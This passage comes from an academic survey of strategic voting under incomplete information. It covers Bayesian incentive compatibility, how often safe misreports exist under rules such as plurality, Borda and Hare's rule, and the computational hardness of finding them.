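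In the uniform case, a voter considers all profiles equally likely. Under a neutral rule, which treats alternatives alike, an alternative's chance of winning then depends only on its place on her ballot. If the rule also keeps the same winner when a voter moves that winner up one place, moving an alternative up never reduces its chance of winning, so she does best by ranking the alternatives in her true order of preference. Positional rules that break ties by one voter's ranking meet both conditions.

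Two voters with the rankings abc and acb, who both rank a first, show why other independent beliefs are so restrictive. If a were more likely to win after a report of acb than after abc, the abc voter would lie, at least if she cared about little else. If a were less likely to win, the acb voter would lie for the same reason. To prevent both lies, a must have exactly the same chance of winning after either ballot. For a generic belief, two different sets of profiles never have exactly the same probability, so a must win at the same profiles after both ballots. Majumdar and Sen show that restrictions of this kind leave only rules under which honesty is best whatever the others do, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

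Randomising the rule helps somewhat. For two voters, *Ordinally Bayesian incentive compatible probabilistic voting rules* (Majumdar and Roy, 2021) identifies randomised rules that are anonymous, efficient and incentive compatible for a generic independent belief, and that do not simply choose a random voter's favourite.

### Beliefs that depend on the voter's own ranking

The argument for dictatorship fails if an abc voter and an acb voter have different beliefs about the others. People often assume that others share their views. Bhargava and colleagues formalize this as top-set correlation, which means that for every k below m, a voter thinks it more likely that all the others have the same set of k alternatives on top as she does than that they all have any other particular set of k on top.

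In the plurality example, this implies that an abc voter has α > β and a bac voter has β > α, so both do best by voting honestly. Voter 3 is in the same position as voter 2, and voter 1 never gains by lying. Small changes in beliefs do not alter this result, because the inequalities are strict.

Bhargava and colleagues require this robustness in general. They prove that a unanimous rule can achieve it for some top-set correlated beliefs if and only if every gain from lying has a matching loss. If a lie changes the winner from x to y, and the voter prefers y, there must be another profile where the same lie changes the winner from an alternative at least as good as y to one at least as bad as x. In the plurality example, voting for b can change the winner from c to b, but it can also change the winner from a to c. A lie that could help but never hurt would be a safe misreport for an uninformed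 voter, so the condition is a stricter form of immunity with no information.

The beliefs in their proof are rather extreme, since each voter thinks it more likely than not that all the others have exactly her ranking. A second theorem, which needs much less correlation, shows that every unanimous rule in the class described above for uniform beliefs is robustly incentive compatible for some correlated beliefs arbitrarily close to uniform. So a slight tendency to expect agreement can be enough to protect a rule. The beliefs must be correlated in the right way, however, and those of an environmentalist who knows that she belongs to a small minority are not.

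### Identical and coarse beliefs

In a large election, a voter may regard the others' rankings as independent draws from the same distribution. Andrew McLennan proved in 2011 that even if honesty has to be best only for beliefs of this kind, an anonymous and Pareto-optimal rule that may use chance must be random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and elects her favourite. So no single-winner rule without chance meets all three conditions.

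Letting the rule make a bad choice with a tiny probability ε does not avoid the impossibility result, as Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) show in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*. They require only that, for every alternative x, x wins with probability at least 1−ε in at least one profile where all ballots rank it first. Every alternative's chance of winning must then be within a constant multiple of ε of its chance under random dictatorship, and the constant does not grow with the number of voters, n. A simpler extension of McLennan's proof would give a bound of about εn, which is uninformative when ε is 1/n.

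These theorems require honest reporting under every possible distribution, including those in which one alternative is only slightly ahead. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (Leung, Lui and Pass, 2018) drops this requirement. It assumes that every probability in a voter's belief is a multiple of some step, such as 5%, and that the electorate is large relative to the fineness of the steps.

Plurality still fails. A cab voter may believe that each of the others is equally likely to report abc or bac. Her favourite has no chance, and voting for a raises her expected utility by an amount of the order of 1/√n. The remedy is to change what happens in close races:

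1. Count first places. If one alternative leads all the others by more than a margin of roughly √n votes, it wins.
2. Otherwise, keep the alternatives within that margin of the leader, eliminate the rest and count again.
3. If nothing more can go, use plurality among those that remain.

In the example, a and b are almost certain to finish within the margin of each other, so c drops out whether or not the voter abandons it, and her ballot then counts for a anyway. In general, two alternatives either have equal expected support or differ by at least one step. With 10,000 voters and steps of 5%, one step is 500 votes, while √n is 100. A single ballot is therefore extremely unlikely to affect who drops out. The remaining alternatives have equal expected support, and voting honestly is best in a plurality vote between them.

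To remove the tiny incentive to lie that remains under their main rule, Leung and colleagues use a different rule, one that strictly rewards honesty, with exponentially small probability. This step assumes that utilities are also coarse. The result depends heavily on the numbers being round, since a voter who distinguishes 50.1% from 49.9% may need a far larger electorate before the guarantee applies to her. Under the main rule, as under Hare's rule, moving an alternative up on a ballot can make it lose.

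### From possible profiles to probabilities

Surugue and Destercke's model, which can put different weights on nested sets of scores, connects the safe-misreport test with expected utility. Under their pessimistic criterion, a voter should lie if, across all the probability distributions that fit her information, the lowest expected gain is not negative and the highest is positive. This criterion reduces to the safe-misreport test when she knows only which scores are possible, and to ordinary expected utility when she has a single distribution.

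The other criteria are less cautious. One spreads each weight evenly over the scores in its set and then calculates the expected gain. Another takes a weighted average of the lowest and highest expected gains. In the earlier plurality election, a cab voter learned that b led among the other three voters. If a fair draw breaks ties and her utilities for c, a and b are 10, 8 and 0, voting for a instead of c gains her 4 if the others voted b, b, a, loses her 5 if they voted b, b, c, and changes nothing if all three voted for b. She doubts that c has another supporter, so she puts a weight of 0.8 on the set of the two cases in which nobody else votes for c, and 0.2 on the set of all three cases.

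Her lowest expected gain is 0.2 × (−5) = −1, so the lie is not profitable under the pessimistic criterion. Spreading the weights evenly gives an expected gain of about 1.5, so the lie is profitable under that test. It is also profitable under the mixture as long as the lowest gain counts for less than 80%.

The table compares what the tests ask of a voter and how plurality does in a large electorate with a fixed tie-breaking order.

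| Test | What the voter must know or believe | When a lie counts | Plurality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe misreport | Which profiles are possible | Never worse, sometimes better | Immune with no information, manipulable with outcome information |
| Obvious manipulation | What each ballot can lead to | Better best or worst case | Immune |
| Obvious group manipulation | The same for joint ballots, and the members' rankings | A better extreme case for every member | Manipulable |
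| Worst-case strategy-proofness | That honesty will bring its worst result | Better at one such profile | Manipulable |
| Safe strategic vote | Everyone's true ranking | Some group of like-minded liars gains, and no number of them does harm | Manipulable |
| Bayesian incentive compatibility | The probability of every profile | Higher expected utility for some utilities that fit the ranking | Depends on beliefs |

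Hiding poll results can leave a voter without a safe misreport or change the probabilities they assign to other voters' ballots. It can't remove an obvious manipulation, because a voter can find one by knowing only the voting rule.

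## How often a safe misreport exists and how hard it is to find

Voters may be able to manipulate a manipulable rule in almost every election or hardly ever. Researchers usually compare such rules by the share of all (m!)ⁿ profiles at which at least one voter has an incentive to misreport, a measure that goes back to Shmuel Nitzan (1985) and Jerry Kelly (1988).

Treating this share as a probability assumes that all profiles are equally likely, as if each voter picked a ranking at random, independently of the others. Real voters often agree with each other, and some candidates are far more popular than others. The shares are therefore better for comparing rules than for predicting how often voters will misreport.

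### Why less information can raise the share

Suppose four voters use plurality to choose among three alternatives, and ties stay unbroken. The table sorts the profiles by how many first places the alternatives get.

| First places | Share of profiles | Safe lie with full information | Safe lie with outcome information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 3/81 | never | never |
| 3, 1, 0 | 24/81 | never | in half of them |
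| 2, 2, 0 | 18/81 | never | never |
| 2, 1, 1 | 36/81 | in three quarters | in three quarters |

With full information, some voter can gain by lying at 27 of every 81 profiles, or one third. Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues report the same share in *Computing the Degree of Manipulability in the Case of Multiple Choice*. With outcome information, the share rises to 39 of 81, or 48%.

The increase comes entirely from the second row. Suppose a gets three votes and b gets one, from a voter with the ranking bca. If she sees all the ballots, she knows she can't change anything. If she hears only that a won alone, then as far as she knows, c may also have got a vote, and voting for c would produce a tie between a and c. Voting for c is therefore a safe misreport, and the profile counts as manipulable even though the misreport wouldn't change the result there.

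This is consistent with the theorem that more information never makes a manipulable rule immune, because the theorem concerns only whether the share is zero. If the share is zero for well-informed voters, it is also zero for voters who know less, but a positive share can rise or fall when voters know less.

Veselova measured the effect for plurality, negative plurality, Borda, Copeland, plurality with runoff and Hare's rule. The 2016 working paper, published in a journal in 2020, covers elections with three alternatives and 3 to 15 voters, under full information and eight less detailed kinds of poll announcement. Either voters compare sets of tied winners by leximin or leximax, or the rule breaks ties alphabetically.

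Determining whether a misreport is safe requires examining every profile in the voter's information set, so random sampling would have been awkward. Veselova therefore covered all the profiles. Because the six rules ignore who cast which ballot, profiles with the same number of each type of ballot are equivalent, and only one from each such group had to be checked. For 15 voters, this reduces about 470 billion profiles to 15,504.

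Under plurality, Borda, runoff and Hare's rule, the share was almost always higher when voters knew only the outcome than when they knew everything, and it approached 100% as the number of voters grew. Veselova proves that this continues in larger electorates under plurality. Any voter who ranks the sole winner last can safely vote for her second choice, and a large electorate nearly always has such a voter. For example, if the winner has six of 15 first places, each of the other nine voters ranks it last with probability one half, so the chance that none of them does is 1 in 512.

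The most extreme case is a Borda election with three voters and three alternatives, where voters compare sets by leximin. With full information, someone can gain by lying at 66 of the 216 profiles. If voters know only the majority graph, someone has a safe lie at all 216:

- **The graph has no cycle.** Suppose a beats b and c, and b beats c. Two voters rank a above b and two rank b above c, so at least one of the three has the ranking abc. The graph guarantees that a has at least 4 points, b at most 4 and c at most 2. If the abc voter reports acb, she breaks any tie between a and b in a's favour, and c still can't catch up.
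- **The graph has a cycle.** Each alternative then has 3 points, so all three win. An abc voter can make b win alone by reporting bac, and leximin ranks {b} above {a, b, c}.

Some announcements lower the share. It fell to zero for plurality, negative plurality and Hare's rule when voters knew only the majority graph. With outcome information, negative plurality was immune under alphabetical tie-breaking, and its share was lower than under full information when ties stayed unbroken. Copeland's share depended heavily on whether the number of voters was odd or even. With outcome information, it peaked close to 100%, but for leximax voters it was zero whenever the number of voters was odd.

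Under positional rules, knowing the scores gives the same share as full information, because it is just as useful to a manipulator.

### How often the lie works

Veselova concludes that the simple share is a poor guide when information is incomplete, and proposes two other measures. The first counts only profiles at which a safe lie actually improves the result. For plurality with outcome information, this equals the share under full information, which is 27 of the 81 profiles in the four-voter election. The second measure is the average, over all profiles, of the highest chance of success that any voter with a safe lie has, given what she knows.

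In the four-voter election, the bca voter's lie works in three quarters of the cases she considers possible. A single vote matters less in larger electorates. Veselova proves that under plurality, as the number of voters grows, the average chance of success tends to zero, while the share of profiles in which some voter has a safe lie tends to 100%. With alphabetical tie-breaking and more than ten voters who know only the final winner, the two measures differ by more than 75 percentage points.

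### When other voters may lie too

So far each voter has assumed that everyone else votes honestly. In *Simultaneous manipulation under incomplete information*, Veselova and Karabekyan drop this assumption for 12 rules, with three alternatives, up to 20 voters and alphabetical tie-breaking. In their second model, a voter expects that everyone else with a safe lie will tell it, and she lies only if doing so still can't hurt her. In their third, she allows for any subset of these voters lying.

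Suppose six voters use plurality and hear only that c won. A voter with the ranking abc could safely vote for b if the others were honest. But the others might be two voters with the ranking bac and three who rank c first. The two bac voters could also safely misreport, by voting for a. If they do and she votes honestly, a and c tie with three votes each, and a wins. If she votes for b instead, c wins with three votes to two for a, so she would have done better to vote honestly.

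When voters have full information, the possibility that others will also lie makes little difference. Accounting for it removes at most 6% of all profiles from the count of manipulable profiles for plurality, and at most 4% for Borda. It matters much more when voters have less information. When voters were told only who won and ignored each other's lies, close to 100% of profiles were manipulable under ten of the 12 rules once there were more than six voters. The table shows the share that remains manipulable with 20 voters who expect the others to lie.

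| What voters hear | Plurality | Borda | Negative plurality | Hare's rule | Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final winner after tie-breaking | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 31% |
| All tied winners | 38% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Order of the alternatives | 42% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

Allowing for any subset of liars does not change these figures. Veselova and Karabekyan also prove that, for every positional rule and number of alternatives, the share is zero once the electorate is large enough, if voters know only the final winner and expect the others to lie. Copeland's 31% depends on the number of voters being even, since the share is zero with 19 voters.

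The jump from 0% to 38% for plurality, which seems large when the announcement adds only whether there was a tie, comes mainly from elections that b wins outright. A voter with the ranking cab can then safely vote for a, which would win a tie against b. A voter with the ranking acb has no matching misreport, because c would lose a tie against b, so the cab voters need not fear that anyone will switch from a to c.

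Like-minded voters may also help each other. Veselova (2023), in *Information, interaction and manipulation in voting*, assumes that all voters with the same ranking tell the same lie, and that each of them considers every size the group might have. In computations for the same six rules, groups had a safe lie at least as often as individuals did, except under negative plurality and in one Borda case. Under negative plurality, if all members of a group stop ranking their last choice last, they may well make that candidate win. If voters know only the final winner, groups and individuals have a safe lie equally often, which Veselova proves for all positional rules.

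Groups do have an advantage under plurality with alphabetical tie-breaking when voters hear about ties. If a wins outright, one extra vote for a rival can at best create a tie, which a still wins. As the electorate grows, the share for individuals therefore tends to 1 − 1/m with m alternatives, or two thirds with three. A group can add several votes at once, so its share tends to 1.

These results assume that every like-minded voter joins in. A later chapter of the thesis, written with Hans Peters, examines what happens under full information when a group would gain by lying together but some members stay honest. The result is never worse than if all had been honest under plurality and negative plurality, but it can be under Borda with five or more alternatives.

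### How comparisons between tied sets change the count

Aleskerov and colleagues leave ties unbroken and vary only how fully informed voters compare sets of winners. The table gives their shares for three alternatives. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and uses Borda otherwise.

| Rule | 3 voters, leximin | 3 voters, leximax | 4 voters, leximin | 4 voters, leximax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
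| Plurality | 22% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| Negative plurality | 11% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| Borda | 31% | 42% | 36% | 40% |
| Black's rule | 6% | 17% | 24% | 28% |

With three voters, plurality is easier to manipulate than negative plurality if voters use leximin, and much harder if they use leximax. Under plurality, voters can manipulate only when there is a three-way tie, which occurs at 6 of every 27 profiles. A voter who prefers a to b to c can then make b the sole winner by voting for b. Leximin ranks {b} above {a, b, c}, while leximax ranks it below.

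Under negative plurality, both kinds of voter gain when all three ballots have the same last place, because any voter can then turn a two-way tie into a win for her favourite. These elections account for the 11%. A leximax voter can also gain when a wins alone with no last places, b has one and c has two. If her ranking is bac, she can rank a last instead of c, which makes all three alternatives tie and gives her favourite a chance. A leximin voter would refuse, because c might win too.

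Alphabetical tie-breaking often gives lower figures, such as 19% instead of 33% for plurality with four voters. A study that uses it for convenience may therefore understate how often voters could gain when ties are left unbroken.

Another kind of uncertainty arises when the extension cannot compare a lie's result with the honest one. In *On the bounds of weak manipulability of majoritarian aggregation procedures*, Aleskerov, Karabekyan and colleagues (2019) generated a million random profiles and computed two shares for each of 13 rules based on majority contests. The lower share counts a lie only if the extension ranks its result above the honest one. The upper share also counts a lie if the extension cannot compare the two results.

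With five alternatives, 19 voters and Kelly's extension, the lower share is 0% for the top cycle and 39% for Copeland, but the upper share is 63% for the top cycle and 55% for Copeland. The top cycle's advantage depends on voters not lying when they cannot compare the resulting outcome with the honest one. If they also lied in those cases, Copeland would do slightly better. Using Gärdenfors's extension raises Copeland's lower share only to 43% and leaves the other three figures unchanged.

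### How hard it is to find a safe lie

Under Borda, a voter who knows every other ballot can quickly find a safe misreport if one exists. Conitzer and colleagues show that the problem becomes NP-hard when she knows only part of each ranking, even if at most four pairs of alternatives per ballot are unknown. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

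Their proof shows that a fast method for finding safe lies would also solve a puzzle that is already known to be hard, exact cover by 3-sets. The puzzle gives q elements and a list of triples of these elements, and asks whether some of the triples together contain every element exactly once. The proof turns each puzzle into a Borda election:

1. The alternatives are w, c, d and one for each element. The voter's true ranking starts wcd, and she considers a false ranking that starts wdc and is otherwise the same.
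2. Each triple becomes one ballot. It ranks the triple's three elements above d, and the other alternatives below d. The voter does not know where w stands relative to these four, so four pairs are unknown.
3. Further ballots, which she knows in full, fix the scores. If w is at the top of every triple ballot, w leads c by 4q/3 points, and c leads each element by one point. Alternative d is too far behind to win, and c wins all ties.

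The lie only moves a point from c to d, so it makes a difference only if c would win under honest voting. For c to win, w must lose at least 4q/3 points on the triple ballots. Whenever w drops below an element, that element gains a point, and no element can gain more than one without overtaking c. The elements can therefore gain at most q of the lost points in total, so d must gain at least the remaining q/3.

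But d gains a point from a ballot only if w drops below all four alternatives, which also gives a point to each element of that ballot's triple. There must be at least q/3 such ballots, and no two of their triples can share an element, so the triples contain every element exactly once and solve the puzzle. Conversely, given any solution, w can be placed so that w, c and all the elements tie. Honest voting then elects c, and the lie elects w, the voter's favourite. The lie is therefore safe exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

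Each triple ballot leaves five possible positions for w, so 20 such ballots allow about 95 trillion profiles. The proof covers the question of whether one particular lie is safe. Conitzer and colleagues state the same result for the question of whether any safe lie exists, and they classify several other rules:

| Rule | Full information | Partly known rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, negative plurality | easy | easy |
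| Borda, Copeland, maximin | easy | NP-hard |
| Voting trees (knockout contests decided by majority) | easy | NP-hard |
| Hare's rule | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Ranked pairs (accepts majorities from largest to smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle) | NP-hard | NP-hard |

Finding a safe misreport remains easy under plurality because only first places count. The manipulator can list the alternatives that each voter might rank first. Checking whether some combination of these choices produces given vote totals is then a network-flow problem, which fast algorithms can solve. The manipulator needs to run such checks for only m−1 lies, one for each alternative she could falsely rank first.

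Conitzer and colleagues find the hardness results encouraging because hiding even a little information can make safe lies hard to find. But NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and the same paper cites evidence that manipulation under full information is often easy in typical cases. It calls computational complexity a weak barrier for that reason. A voter can also take a small risk instead of calculating whether a lie is safe.

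The difficulty of finding a safe misreport also depends on the form of the voter's information. Under Borda, for example, a voter who hears that her third choice is the sole winner can find the safe swap without any calculation. The difficulty of finding a safe misreport from partly known rankings therefore does not prevent manipulation by voters who learn a published result.

The proof needs a separate alternative for every element of the puzzle, so the number of alternatives has to grow with the puzzle. With three alternatives, there are only six possible rankings, and a computer can go through the voters one at a time, recording which ballot counts are still possible. For 100 voters, there are fewer than 100 million such counts, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.
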